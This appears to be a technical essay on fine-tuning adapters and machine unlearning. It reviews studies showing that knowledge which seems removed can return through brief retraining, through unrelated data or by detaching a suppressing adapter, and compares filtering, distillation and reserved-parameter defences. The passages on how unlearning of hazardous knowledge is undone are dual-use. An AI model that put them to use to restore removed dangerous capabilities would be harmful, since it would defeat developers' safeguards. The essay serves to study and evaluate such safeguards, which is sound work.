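Even an adapter that teaches something new usually relies on what the base model already has. Jeong and colleagues trained rank-16 adapters to translate between English and made-up languages. The table shows how well Qwen3.5-9B translated from English, scored from 0 to 100 by overlap with a reference translation.

| Language | Before training | After about 1 million training tokens |
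|---|---|---|
| Quenya (Tolkien's Elvish) | 8.6 | 68.3 |
| Klingon | 7.9 | 56.5 |
| Interlingua | 58.3 | 70.8 |
| Esperanto | 49.5 | 54.3 |

Interlingua and Esperanto borrow most of their words from European languages, so the base model could already produce much of the translation. Scores for Quenya and Klingon, which have largely invented vocabularies, stayed low for the first 16,000 training tokens and then rose steeply, which looks much more like the model learning something new. But even those adapters would be useless without a base model that already knew English and what translation is.

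In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) more precisely separated what fine-tuning adds from what the base model already has. They assigned a random animal to each continent, then taught models the animals for some places without mentioning continents. If Paris goes with "crab", a model that groups places by continent should also answer "crab" for Munich. Because the animals are random, models can only learn them from fine-tuning, but the grouping has to come from the base model.

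When the experiment was repeated with 70 kinds of fact and 11 models, the new labels carried over to untrained examples mainly where a linear probe could read the old grouping from the base model's activations. Within each model, how well the probe could read the grouping correlated with how well the labels carried over at 0.87 to 0.92. The base model's ability to state the old facts was a weaker predictor of carry-over.

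A medical adapter would probably work in the same way. Suppose a hospital trains one on leaflets for drugs that came out after the base model's pretraining, and one leaflet describes a new beta blocker. A nurse asks whether a patient with asthma can take it, and the model warns against it. The adapter supplied the link between the drug's name and its class. The base model understood the question, knew that beta blockers can narrow the airways, and drew the conclusion. (As the two-step questions showed, it might also have failed to connect the new fact with the old one.)

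Detaching the adapter removes the link, along with any doses and side effects stored in it and any tendency to answer in the hospital's preferred form. The base model retains what it learned about beta blockers and asthma, and could probably give the same warning if the nurse pasted the leaflet into the prompt. Without the leaflet, it would have to guess. It might guess the drug's class correctly, because the names of beta blockers usually end in "-olol", but the name doesn't indicate the dose.

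## Relearning after removal, and what slows it

Developers can't detach what a model learned in pretraining the way they can detach an adapter. Instead they use unlearning, which is further training meant to remove particular knowledge or abilities. A model that then fails every question on the subject may have lost the knowledge, or it may only have stopped showing it. The usual way to find out is to retrain the model briefly and see how fast the knowledge returns.

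### Savings

The idea is older than neural networks. In 1885 the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus described an effect now known as savings: people relearn material they seem to have forgotten faster than they learned it the first time. As a fraction,

savings = 1 − (cost of relearning / cost of learning it new)

If a list took 20 repetitions to learn and takes 15 to relearn, the savings are 25%, even if the person couldn't recall any of it before relearning.

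Savings can last into adulthood. Korean-born adoptees who grew up in Sweden and the Netherlands remember no Korean, but they relearn its sound contrasts unusually fast. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) note in *Lost but not erased* that the Swedish group's advantage covered only sounds. These adoptees did worse on Korean grammar than Swedes who weren't adopted.

Plantinga and colleagues used speech-recognition networks to imitate a child adopted into a new language. A network first learned German and then trained only on French until its accuracy on German fell to 25.9%, close to the 25.4% it would have scored by ignoring the audio. When German returned to the training data, the network reached 70% accuracy in 14% fewer steps than one that had learned only French, and in 13% fewer than one that had learned English before French. The advantage shrank most when the researchers replaced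 the four lowest layers, which process sound before it becomes recognisable as speech sounds, with those of a French-only network.

Palit and colleagues point out that neural networks of the 1980s and 1990s also showed savings, meaning they relearned forgotten material faster than they had first learned it, and that training them on unrelated material sometimes restored what they had forgotten. Harvey and Stone described this recovery in their 1996 paper "Unicycling Helps Your French".

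Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, measured how much faster Qwen2.5-1.5B relearns a single fact, using invented facts such as "Myrorak's element is zoridium". One copy of the model learned the fact. A control copy saw the name and the answer, but never in the same sentence. Both copies then trained on other new facts until the first copy's answers had moved most of the way back to the control's. When Zhou taught both copies the original fact, the first copy needed about 0.7 fewer updates than the control. That is about 18% of the median of nearly four updates that the model needed to learn facts from a separate set it had never seen.

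A third copy, which had learned a wrong element for Myrorak, had no advantage over the control. The advantage in relearning therefore seems to come from having learned the fact, not from practice at the question. The result covers only one model and only partial forgetting, since the first copy still favoured the right answer slightly more than the control did. The first copy's advantage in relearning remained after Zhou adjusted for this.

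Completely new facts took hardly more than three updates to learn, so a removed fact that returns after three updates was not necessarily there all along.

### The never-trained control

Fast recovery alone is weak evidence that the ability survived, because a model can also learn it from scratch during retraining. To separate the two, researchers can give the same retraining to a control model that never had the ability but is otherwise as similar as possible, and compare the two models' scores at each step. If the suppressed model recovers in 20 steps and the control needs 25, most of the recovery was ordinary learning, whereas if the control needs 2,000, nearly all of the ability was still there.

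Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, show that a model's answers can be misleading unless its relearning speed is also compared with a control's. They pretrained a small model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a control on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the control's next-token probabilities on both English and Korean text until the two models' outputs hardly differed. Judged by its output, the bilingual model appeared to have no more Korean ability than the control. But when they retrained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster at every learning rate they tried.

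The control had seen only half as much text in total, which might have put it at a disadvantage. A second version of the experiment, in which the models had to unlearn multiplication and division, avoided this by replacing those problems with extra English text in the control's training. The result was the same.

Unlearning methods usually aim to make a model answer as if it had never seen the unwanted material. Lee and colleagues' model did this almost perfectly, but its weights still contained the Korean it had learned.

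### Recovery from unrelated data

Another way to tell recovery from teaching is to retrain the model on something else and see whether the removed knowledge returns. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Deeb and Roger made a model unlearn the business questions in MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exams. Fine-tuning the model on unrelated subjects such as chemistry undid the unlearning. Some of that recovery could have come from renewed practice at multiple-choice questions, but later experiments have ruled out this kind of explanation more firmly.

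Other researchers had concluded that text restores more when its topic is closer to the removed material. Yoon and colleagues found that the sets of text closer in topic had also been larger, so the models had received more updates. With equal numbers of updates, and with each run scored at its best point, most of the difference disappeared. In one test on Harry Potter trivia, meaningless "Lorem ipsum" filler restored about as much as passages about Harry. (The score measured overlap with the original model's answers, so it may partly show the model going back to writing normal sentences.)

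The researchers suspected that sentence form matters more than topic in relearning, and tested this with questions about 200 invented authors. They made a Llama-2-7B chat model that knew all 200 unlearn ten of them. They then retrained it, in some runs on other questions about those ten, such as where they were born, and in the rest on questions asking for the full names of different authors. After retraining, they asked the model for the full names of the ten.

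Retraining on questions about other authors restored more of the missing names than retraining on questions about the same ten authors, with all three unlearning methods. One method, gradient ascent, runs training in reverse to make the unwanted text less likely. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, questions about the same ten authors restored nothing, even though they mentioned the names the test asked for. Name questions about other authors restored missing names within a few updates. None of the missing names appeared in that retraining data, so the model must still have stored them.

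Yoon and colleagues found that this happened because the unlearning had lowered the probability of the stock wording, "The full name of the author is", more than the probability of the names that followed. Retraining on questions of the same form restored the wording, which also brought back the names.

They therefore reworded the questions in many ways before unlearning. After 50 unlearning steps on the reworded questions, retraining on the name questions about other authors no longer restored anything. The model also kept more of what it was supposed to remember, with an overlap score of 0.41 on the other 190 authors, compared with 0.10 after unlearning with the original wording. This comparison doesn't show how well the method would resist retraining on the removed facts themselves.

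Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, examined the weights of two-layer networks trained to recognise logical clauses such as "values 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all true". Each clause stood for one piece of knowledge, and the researchers could read from the weights where the network stored it. After they erased a clause with gradient ascent, retraining on that clause restored it in a median of 7 passes through the data. Retraining only on other clauses restored it within 60 passes in 46% of runs. When they instead erased the clause by subtracting the weight change that comes from training harder on it, retraining only on other clauses restored it in 83% of runs.

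Kodama and colleagues conclude that retraining reverses the erasing update. During recovery, the weights moved almost exactly along the line on which erasing had moved them. The share of the movement along that line was close to 1, while a random movement would average about 0.42 for a clause with four values.

The evidence for this is weaker than the figure suggests. The measure ignores whether the weights moved forwards or backwards along the line, and clauses that nobody had erased scored nearly as high. The values in a clause all play the same role, so almost any training may move their weights up or down together. That alone would put both movements on the same line. The erased clause came back, which is solid evidence that knowledge survived, but how it came back is less certain.

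### How long suppressed rules last

In the grammar study by Luo and colleagues, models soon stopped using rules that were missing from the fine-tuning text, but they could still interpret those rules for orders of magnitude longer. The study also shows how relearning changes over that time.

The grammar builds each 16-token sequence in four levels. A symbol at the top expands into two symbols, each of those expands into two more, and so on down to the tokens. The models stopped using the deleted rules level by level, starting from the bottom. The time this took grew as 3^(ℓ/2) for level ℓ, counted from the bottom (3 is the number of expansions each symbol kept), so the top level took about five times as long as the bottom one. Luo and colleagues think this is because a high-level rule has only a weak effect on any single token, which gives fine-tuning a weaker signal.

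Under the earlier account of steady and random pushes, the time to lose the behaviour grows as 1/η, where η is the learning rate, and the time to lose the representations grows as 1/η². Slower training should therefore leave more of the representations intact when the behaviour disappears. By then, about 1/η steps have passed, and random pushes have moved the weights by about η × √(1/η) = √η. Training at a hundredth of the learning rate reduces this drift to a tenth.

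To check whether random pushes cause the slow loss, the researchers stopped the training from pushing down tokens that were already very unlikely. The use of deleted rules then levelled off at a low rate, but the representations decayed exactly as before. Strong weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights a little at every step, made the representations decay sooner.

Prompting revealed little of the surviving knowledge. When the researchers gave a fine-tuned model the first half of a sequence, written partly with deleted rules, it interpreted that half correctly but almost always used permitted rules for the rest.

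They then retrained fine-tuned models on the full grammar and counted the steps until deleted rules made up 45% of the rules in use (the normal share is 50%). When retraining began after the behaviour had gone but before the representations decayed, the models relearned the rules at the upper three levels faster than a network with random weights learned them, with the largest advantage at the top level. When retraining began after the representations had decayed, only the top level still had an advantage.

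The lowest-level rules, which determine the pairs of neighbouring tokens, always came back more slowly than a new network learned them, so their savings were negative. A new network learns these pairs in very few steps, while a fine-tuned one first has to undo the suppression. Relearning was slower even while a linear probe could still decode the symbols behind the deleted pairs almost perfectly. This experiment used a single run, so the exact times may not be reliable.

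Slow relearning can be as misleading as fast relearning about how much knowledge survives, because relearning time also depends on how strongly the model suppresses that knowledge. In these models, relearning began to take longer well before the representations decayed, because continued fine-tuning kept making the deleted rules less probable.

The choice of control also affects how relearning speed is interpreted. In the English and French experiment, a model fine-tuned on English for 1,000 steps or more relearned French almost as slowly as a model that had only ever seen English, which still learned French faster than a network with random weights. If the fine-tuned model had been compared only with the random network, its advantage would have looked like memory of French, when much of it came from knowing English.

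### Facts that return without retraining

A model can seem to forget knowledge that it still stores. Zheng and colleagues named this "spurious forgetting" and found in 2025 that brief training on a few old examples could reverse it. Forgotten knowledge sometimes also returns without old examples. When Palit and colleagues trained models only on new facts, recall of old facts collapsed and then partly recovered.

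To explain the shared push behind the collapse, Palit and colleagues built a very small network that links questions to answers. Its questions resemble one another, so their internal vectors share a part and tend to move together. The answers to the new facts all come from one half of the vocabulary. The push is towards that half, so old facts with answers in the other half become unreadable.

Normalisation, a step in transformers that rescales each vector to a fixed length, makes the problem worse. Suppose the part of a vector that identifies one fact has length 1, and the shared push adds a part of length 3 at right angles to it. The total length is then √10, or about 3.16. Rescaling the vector to length 1 shrinks the identifying part to about 0.32.

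The shared push leads the network to the right half of the vocabulary but doesn't distinguish one new fact from another, so the network has to learn each fact separately. Once it has, the push drowns out the parts that identify the facts. Training then reduces the push, and the old facts become readable again. In networks without normalisation, the old facts never came back. Small changes specific to each fact also build up throughout training and cause the slow, lasting decline.

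A transformer trained on invented biographies behaved the same way. The researchers averaged the change in its token scores over all the old facts of one kind, such as people's home towns. When they subtracted that average, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. The number of training steps needed to reach the low point varied by a factor of three across learning rates and batch sizes, but the model had always learned roughly the same share of the new facts by then.

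This may also explain why old facts didn't return in OLMo 2 1B when the new facts were about real products. A model can often tell from a car's name that its maker is a car company, so a shared push still helps with the answer, and training wouldn't be expected to remove it. The features that let a model generalise to new facts may therefore keep old ones hidden.

A similar process might explain some of the recovery from unrelated data. If unlearning hides many facts through one shared change, training that reverses the change for other facts would also bring back the hidden ones. This is a guess, because Palit and colleagues didn't study unlearning.

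### Distilling the suppressed model

Lee and colleagues also trained a network with random weights to copy the English-only control, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the control did. This suggested that unlearning could be made to last by first suppressing the unwanted ability, then training a new network from random weights to copy the suppressed model's token probabilities on ordinary text. Copying a model this way is the original form of distillation. The new network learns only from the suppressed model's outputs and inherits none of its weights.

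Networks distilled from models that had been through unlearning relearned Korean, or multiplication and division, much more slowly than models that had only been through unlearning. In some cases they were almost as slow as a model that had never seen the material. This was tested with three unlearning methods, and the result depends on how good the unlearning was. Distillation gave less protection after RMU, a method that pushes the activations for unwanted topics in a random direction. On arithmetic, RMU left 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division and reduced accuracy on addition and subtraction to 62%. Another method left 1.3% and 80%, respectively.

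Training a whole new network is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it:

θ_damaged = (1 − α) · θ_suppressed + α · β · N

Here θ stands for the weights, N is random noise, β sets its scale, and α sets how much of the old network to destroy. The damaged network then learns to copy the suppressed model until it regains at least 95% of that model's performance on the abilities worth keeping, or goes through the pretraining data once. A larger α slows relearning of the removed abilities but requires more repair. At the strongest setting, the method resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the computation and labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

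That is still most of the compute needed for pretraining. With Gemma-2-2B, Lee and colleagues shrank all the weights by a quarter and repaired the model with text equal to 0.015% of its pretraining data. Hazardous knowledge became harder to relearn, but the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. They think the repair was too short. If so, the method may work best for developers who already plan to distil their model.

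Kodama and colleagues' experiments on two-layer networks support the idea that distillation removes more. A distilled network stored its clauses in a completely different arrangement of weights, and retraining on the other clauses never restored the missing one. Retraining on all the clauses, including the missing one, also failed to restore it within 60 passes. But distillation did not prevent relearning when the retraining data contained only examples of the missing clause. The network then recognised the clause again after a median of 17 passes.

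### Filtering the pretraining data

A developer can avoid the need for unlearning by leaving unwanted text out of pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested this with filters of different strengths on 6.9-billion-parameter models trained on 550 billion tokens. The version that best resisted tampering combined a strong filter throughout training with two safeguards added afterwards.

The main difficulty is sorting so much text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites a classifier for hazardous biology that caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous, and using it meant discarding over 8% of the training data. It would still miss 20,000 hazardous documents in a corpus that contained a million of them.

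In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured how quickly fine-tuning can make up for filtering. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed the most medical fifth of an educational web corpus. They then fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers, until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how many million tokens this took.

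| Model size (parameters) | Filtering documents | Filtering single tokens | Filtering documents, then RMU | Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

The last column shows Glarou and Jaggi's own method. After every 50 ordinary training steps, it adds one step of gradient ascent on some of the medical documents that the filter removed. For the largest model, this multiplied the fine-tuning needed to relearn by about 20. The largest model used a weaker suppression setting than the others, so stronger suppression doesn't explain why the effect grows with size.

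The method adds about 2% more training steps and slightly worsens predictions on general text. It does more damage to biology, the subject closest to medicine, though token filtering damaged biology even more in the largest model. In the 521-million-parameter model, starting suppression at the beginning of pretraining produced about 85% as much resistance as starting it 60% of the way through, and did less harm to biology and general knowledge.

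These amounts of fine-tuning are all tiny compared with pretraining. The largest model trained on about 20 billion tokens, so even 2.09 million is only 0.01% of that. Filtering alone failed after 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. But the test probably exaggerates how fast medical knowledge returns. The unfiltered model had learned from educational web pages, so a filtered model could catch up with it partly by learning how research papers are written. On medical question sets, the suppressed model stayed behind the filtered one even after much longer fine-tuning, although by then it resisted relearning no better than a model with token filtering.

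Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that somebody puts in the prompt.

### Confining a topic to removable parameters

Shilov and colleagues wanted a method that tolerated sorting mistakes. They let the model learn the unwanted topic in a small reserved part of the network, then deleted that part after pretraining. In one experiment, the reserved part was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons in each layer.

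When the classifier is confident during training that a document belongs to the unwanted topic, the whole network processes it, but only the reserved part learns from it. When a document is clearly about something else, the reserved part is turned off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. When the classifier is uncertain, the whole network learns from the document.

Unwanted text that the classifier misses falls into the uncertain group, but it still changes mainly the reserved part, because that part already handles the topic. Less of the topic leaked into the rest of the network as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

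To test this on real text, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and removed biology. They then counted how many tokens of fine-tuning brought its predictions on biology back to the level of an ordinary model.

| Method | Tokens needed to relearn biology |
|---|---|
| RMU after pretraining | 13 million |
| Leaving out biology articles | 85 million |
| Leaving out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 92 million |
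| Deleting the reserved part | 92 million |

Deleting the reserved part made relearning as slow as the strictest filter did, but the model kept more of its knowledge of neighbouring subjects. The method also gives the developer two models from one pretraining run, since a copy that keeps the reserved part retains its biology knowledge, but it needed 6% more computation to reach the same quality on general text.

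The filtered Wikipedia models needed several hundred times as many tokens as Glarou and Jaggi's, probably because they had a much harder target. They had to match an ordinary Wikipedia model, which had already trained on biology articles like those in the test. Token counts from different studies are therefore a poor guide to which method is stronger.

The method's main weakness, which filtering shares, is that its advantage disappears if somebody has enough text on the topic. Nobody knows yet whether the reserved part would contain a topic as well in a model thousands of times larger. The developer also has to choose the topic before pretraining. Shilov and colleagues compare the reserved part to a LoRA adapter, because the whole network computes the answer while only a small part learns from the topic's examples. But an adapter is added to a base model that may have already learned about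 the topic during pretraining, so relearning won't necessarily be as slow after an adapter is detached.

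## What remains when an adapter is detached

Unlike unlearning, which changes the weights that hold the unwanted ability, detaching an adapter leaves the base weights as they were, so nobody has to search them for traces of what the adapter did. It is not yet clear how much effort it takes to get the capability from those weights again.

### From frozen weights to recovery cost

To check that a base model stayed frozen, researchers can compare a hash of its weights before and after training. A hash is a short fingerprint that would almost certainly differ if any weight had changed. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) describes a rank-16 LoRA set-up with about 6 million trained parameters that gave a model a new mechanism, in which activations pass through the same block of layers several times. The hash of the base weights was the same after training as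 before.

In *On the Structural Limitations of Weight-Based Neural Adaptation*, Konduru (2026) unloaded adapters from Qwen2.5 models and compared their output probabilities with those of the original models. Two standard measures of the difference were both below 0.000001, the limit of numerical precision.

Recovery cost depends on the weights somebody starts from and on what they bring with them, such as data, computing power and know-how. Call the cost C(W, K), where W is the weights and K is everything else. Detaching returns W to its old value, but it doesn't take away anything people learned or saved while the adapter existed. For someone with the same access to the model as before, therefore,

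C(W, K after) ≤ C(W, K before)

Once the adapter is detached, the capability is no harder to obtain than it was before anyone trained the adapter. A few worked examples will elicit it again if they were enough the first time, but if the adapter learned 3,000 phone numbers, someone has to supply them again.

### Why the relearning results apply only by analogy

A frozen base model contains no traces of an adapter once it is detached, so the fast relearning described in the previous section is not evidence that a detached capability will come back quickly. In those experiments, the model had learned the ability in its own weights, and further training then altered the same weights. Relearning was fast because traces of the ability survived that training.

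A detached model should be compared with a copy of the base model that never had the adapter. The two have identical weights, so they would learn at the same speed given the same training, and the savings in Ebbinghaus's sense are exactly zero. If the detached model regains the ability in five updates, the untouched base would have gained it in five updates too. That speed comes from pretraining, or from whatever other training the base had before the adapter.

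The relearning results show that a network can have an ability that its answers don't reveal. This makes it more plausible that a given base model has such an ability, but it isn't direct evidence about any particular base model.

A developer may use unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge from a base model before releasing it, and somebody may then train an adapter that brings the knowledge back. Detaching the adapter hides the knowledge again, but the traces that unlearning missed are still in the frozen weights, and the next adapter can use them too.

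### What "cheaply" leaves out

Vergara-Browne and colleagues suggest that task complexity could help assess the safety of releasing a model's weights, because it indicates how much the weights help with a dangerous task. But their measure does not include the work of finding the program.

Morris and colleagues needed about 90,000 attempts per training run to find their 13-parameter update, which fits in a 26-byte file. They compared seven learning rates with three random seeds each. If they ran every combination in full, they made about 1.9 million attempts across 21 runs.

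Prompts can be much easier to find. Vergara-Browne and colleagues made one type of prompt by writing a task description by hand and adding two examples, without any tuning.

Finding an update a second time usually takes less work, because something from the first time tends to remain. If the adapter file still exists, almost no work is needed, since anyone with the same base model can attach it again.

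Keeping the training data can also save much of the energy needed to recreate an adapter. *Don't Forget What You Just Learned* (2026) describes a system that trains a small adapter whenever a model makes a mistake. On average, producing the training data for one adapter used 26.6 watt-hours of GPU energy, and training the adapter used 3.7. Someone who had kept the data could rebuild the adapter with about an eighth of the original energy.

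A recipe helps in the same way. Someone who knows which learning rate worked for Morris and colleagues needs one run instead of 21. Even knowing only that the project succeeded is useful. If one of ten plausible methods works, finding it by trying them in random order takes five or six tries on average, and someone who doesn't know that any of them works may give up after three. Deleting an adapter after publishing a detailed paper about it therefore achieves rather little.

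### Recovery with prompts, a fine-tuning service or the weights

A person who can only write prompts can give instructions and examples, generate many answers and choose among them. *Eliciting Fine-Tuned Transformer Capabilities via Inference-Time Techniques* (2025) proves that a base model with the fine-tuning dataset in its prompt can imitate the fine-tuned version to within a stated error. But the proof assumes unlimited computing power, and real prompts have a maximum length, so the result gives little idea of what an actual user could do. The operator can also limit the number of attempts or block certain requests.

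A fine-tuning service lets customers train an adapter on a model whose weights they never see. Customers can teach new capabilities as well as elicit latent ones, if the operator allows it. The operator can screen the training data, or accept example answers but not custom rewards. Without custom rewards, a customer who couldn't write solutions to the Manufactoria problems would have no way to give the partial credit that the training depended on.

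Anyone who holds the weights can train with any reward, add steering vectors or detach somebody else's adapters without permission. They can also test thousands of random changes to the weights, although Gan and Isola found that in small models useful changes are too rare to find without gradient training. The hardware can be modest; *Tina* (2025) lists two L40S graphics cards for reinforcement learning with rank-32 adapters on 1.5-billion-parameter models.

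*Fine Until Fine-Tuned* (Sheikh, 2026) shows how much the type of access can matter. Sheikh used Tinker, Thinking Machines Lab's training service, to train an adapter for Qwen3.5-9B-Base on 579 of the model's own correct solutions to maths problems, repeating each about eight times. The adapted model solved 95.4% of a set of competition problems. Sheikh then trained the same adapter on unrelated instructions at three times the learning rate, and accuracy fell to 59.3%. A comparison model trained on 4,480 solutions, each used once, stayed at about 95% after the same further training.

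Sheikh first tried to recover the ability without training. Whenever the model stopped too early, Sheikh added the word "Wait" and let it continue, up to eight times. This recovered 41% of the extra accuracy that the drilled model had lost. After a harsher second stage of training taught the model to answer without reasoning, the same method recovered only 6.5%.

Further training worked much better. One update raised accuracy from 59.3% to 84.7%, and five updates, using 160 examples in total, closed 98% of the gap to the comparison model. Accuracy rose just as much after twenty updates on responses that showed the format of reasoning but contained almost no mathematics, so the training can't have been reteaching the mathematics.

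Yet before any of this, the base model had solved 94.7% of the problems when Sheikh made it reason before answering. Anyone able to run the base model without the adapter could have recovered the ability with no training.

### An adapter that elicits

Suppose an adapter gets the pretrained Olmo 3 32B to solve 78.4% of GSM8K. Detaching it takes the model back to 29.6% at best. But the 4,358-bit program described earlier reaches 72.2%, recovering at least 87% of the gain. That program is about 545 bytes, roughly the length of a short paragraph, and the 17-megabyte adapter in the earlier example is some 30,000 times larger.

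Someone with only prompt access can recover most of this ability just by typing some worked examples, about as easily as someone who holds the weights. Recovering the last six points may take more data and some training. Detaching an adapter like this changes the model's default behavior, with little effect on what people can get it to do.

### An adapter that teaches facts

An adapter trained on a private phone book adds new information instead of unlocking a latent capability. Once it is detached, no prompt or steering vector can recover the numbers, because the base weights never contained them. With enough sampling, the model would eventually print the right eight digits by chance, but nobody could recognise them without already having the number.

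Access to the weights matters much less here than access to the phone book, because the weights are no help without the relevant page to paste into a prompt. The base model can still use such information, as in the lookup experiments by Gröger and colleagues.

This clean result depends on the facts being new to the base, which was doubtful for the DBpedia facts described earlier.

### An adapter that combines skills

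Many useful adapters probably fall in between, teaching a model to combine steps it can already do. Li and Liu describe tasks that require this as lying behind "barriers", because success depends on a series of unlikely intermediate steps. Sampling complete answers therefore rarely works, even with many attempts.

After the adapter is detached, the base model needs outside help to combine the steps. In Li and Liu's account, a search can keep several partial solutions, a checker can discard bad ones early, and a reward can credit useful steps before the final answer appears. Someone with only prompts could do the first two by hand if they can recognise a good step. Someone who can't recognise one would need training access and a lot of computation, as the Manufactoria problems did.

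After an adapter is detached, the model may also need more information to learn other skills. In experiments by Donoway and colleagues, a model that had first learned multiplication needed much less information to learn a related task. If the multiplication had been stored in an adapter, detaching the adapter would remove that advantage.

### An adapter that suppresses

*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses adapters for unlearning. In some of the model's layers, the adapter multiplies the vector h that the neurons produce by a matrix U. At first U is the identity matrix, which changes nothing.

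For text the model should forget, the researchers look for a small vector a that makes the original answer more likely when added to h. This vector points towards the unwanted knowledge, so they calculate a U that moves h towards −a. To minimize damage to other knowledge, they restrict the change to directions that are almost unused by text the model should keep.

The base weights stay frozen, so removing the adapter brings all the suppressed knowledge back at once. Wang and colleagues present easy removal as an advantage, since full fine-tuning is hard to reverse. It may well be an advantage for an operator who keeps the weights private. But if the operator publishes the base weights, the method offers no protection, because anyone can run the model without the adapter.

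This is the only kind of adapter whose removal makes the model more capable. Sheikh's repeated solutions accidentally had a similar effect after the later training damaged the adapter.

### The objection that LoRA is fully reversible

*From Weights to Activations* (2026), which compares ways to adapt models, rates LoRA as "fully reversible". If that is right, detaching an adapter may undo everything that fine-tuning changed.

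The rating is correct about the update itself. Detaching the adapter removes its own effect, including any facts it stored, and ordinary prompts get the old answers again. This is enough for a hospital that just wants its general-purpose model back.

Detaching the adapter returns the base model to its state before training, when it also failed the task. Failure in that state can't show that the capability is absent, because training produced the capability from those same weights. If anything, the adapter's success is a reason to suspect that the capability is within reach, since the base weights and a small adapter are enough for the task. That success doesn't show how much the base weights contributed.

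### When detaching is not exact

The argument so far has assumed that detaching the adapter restores W exactly. This may not be true if an operator has merged the adapter into the base, because computers store weights with limited precision and have to round W + BA.

*Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks* (Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan, 2026) measured how much of a small adapter update was lost to rounding when it was merged into NVIDIA's 120-billion-parameter Nemotron-3.5. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the median change to a weight before rounding was only 1.5% of the gap between neighbouring values that the format can store. After rounding, only 2.6% of the adapted weights had changed, and the merged model kept 34% of the update's overall size. Merging the same adapter into a release that stores many weights in 8 or 4 bits kept only 7%.

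Subtracting the adapter later can then fail to restore the original weight in two ways. Suppose a format keeps three significant digits, a weight is 0.512 and its update is 0.0002. The sum, 0.5122, rounds to 0.512, so merging changes nothing. Subtracting the update gives 0.5118. Rounding again restores 0.512, but if the software keeps the extra digit, the weight ends up too low because the software has subtracted an update that merging never added. Suppose instead that the weight is 0.0123 and the update is 0.2. The merged value rounds to 0.212, and subtracting the update gives 0.012, so the last digit of the original is permanently lost.

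Errors this small are unlikely to erase a capability from the base, but rounding can visibly change a model's answers. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) compared merged and unmerged versions of 51 checkpoints. The two versions counted as equivalent if they agreed on at least 99% of 3,406 test prompts and had similar scores on three main measures. Only three of the 51 pairs were equivalent, so keeping the original file is the safest way to recover the old model.

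Operators may also run an adapter on a lower-precision copy of its base model. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a post-training system and includes a recipe that trains the adapter in 16-bit precision and serves it on an 8-bit copy of the base. Detaching the adapter then leaves the 8-bit copy, whose behaviour may differ slightly from the original's.

A more serious exception occurs when the base is trained together with its adapter. Some set-ups, for example, also update the token embeddings, so detaching the adapter does not restore the original W. The remaining weights may contain traces of the training, and the relearning results apply directly to this case.

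There is no reliable way to undo direct changes to a model's weights without a saved copy of the originals. When Konduru altered the weights of two Qwen2.5 models directly, even the mildest change left a divergence of 0.17 in one and 0.36 in the other, compared with less than 0.000001 after unloading an adapter. The comparison somewhat favors adapters, because Konduru's test allowed no copy of the original weights, and restoring one would have been just as exact as unloading an adapter.

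Finally, the developer may have updated the base model since the adapter was trained. Detaching the adapter then leaves the new base, which may be better or worse at the task than the old one. The old adapter can still be useful. *ReLoRA* (2026) updates it for the new base without retraining from scratch, using both the adapter and the difference between the old and new base weights.

### The missing experiment

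No published study seems to have trained an adapter, detached it and then measured what it takes to restore the capability. Konduru checked only that the outputs matched. Sheikh measured recovery with the adapter still attached, so the five updates could have built on what remained in the adapter as well as on the base model.

An exactly detached model is the base model, so every study that elicits a capability from a base model already measures how much it takes to recover that capability after detachment. The 545-byte program is one such result. In that sense this experiment is unnecessary, but existing results don't necessarily apply to a particular adapter, which may have a different base, task and target score.

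They also leave out how much people save by keeping something from the first adapter. The energy figures above suggest that keeping the data alone can save most of the energy, but they come from one system that trains very small adapters. For a skill that took hundreds of thousands of attempts to learn, the most useful thing to keep might be the reward or the order of the practice problems.

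## Testing whether a detached capability is still within reach

Results from other models can suggest how much effort it would take to recover a detached capability, but the only way to find out for a particular base model is to test it. A sensible test starts with the methods that need the least effort and records the score and effort at each stage. Any stage can miss an ability or appear to find one that isn't there.

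### Fixing the task and the passing score

The tester should choose the questions and the passing score before seeing any results, because afterwards it is easy to pick whichever score gives the preferred answer. If the model solved 80% of a set of bookkeeping problems with the adapter attached, the tester might decide to count the capability as recovered if the model solves 70% without it. The questions should be newer than the base model's training data, so that correct answers can't come from memorization.

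The tester then runs the base model with the adapter off, using several ordinary prompts, and sorts the failures into wrong answers, answers in the wrong form and refusals. Only wrong answers suggest that the ability is missing. The choice of prompt can matter a lot, as the different baselines in the 13-parameter experiments showed.

### Prompts and repeated attempts

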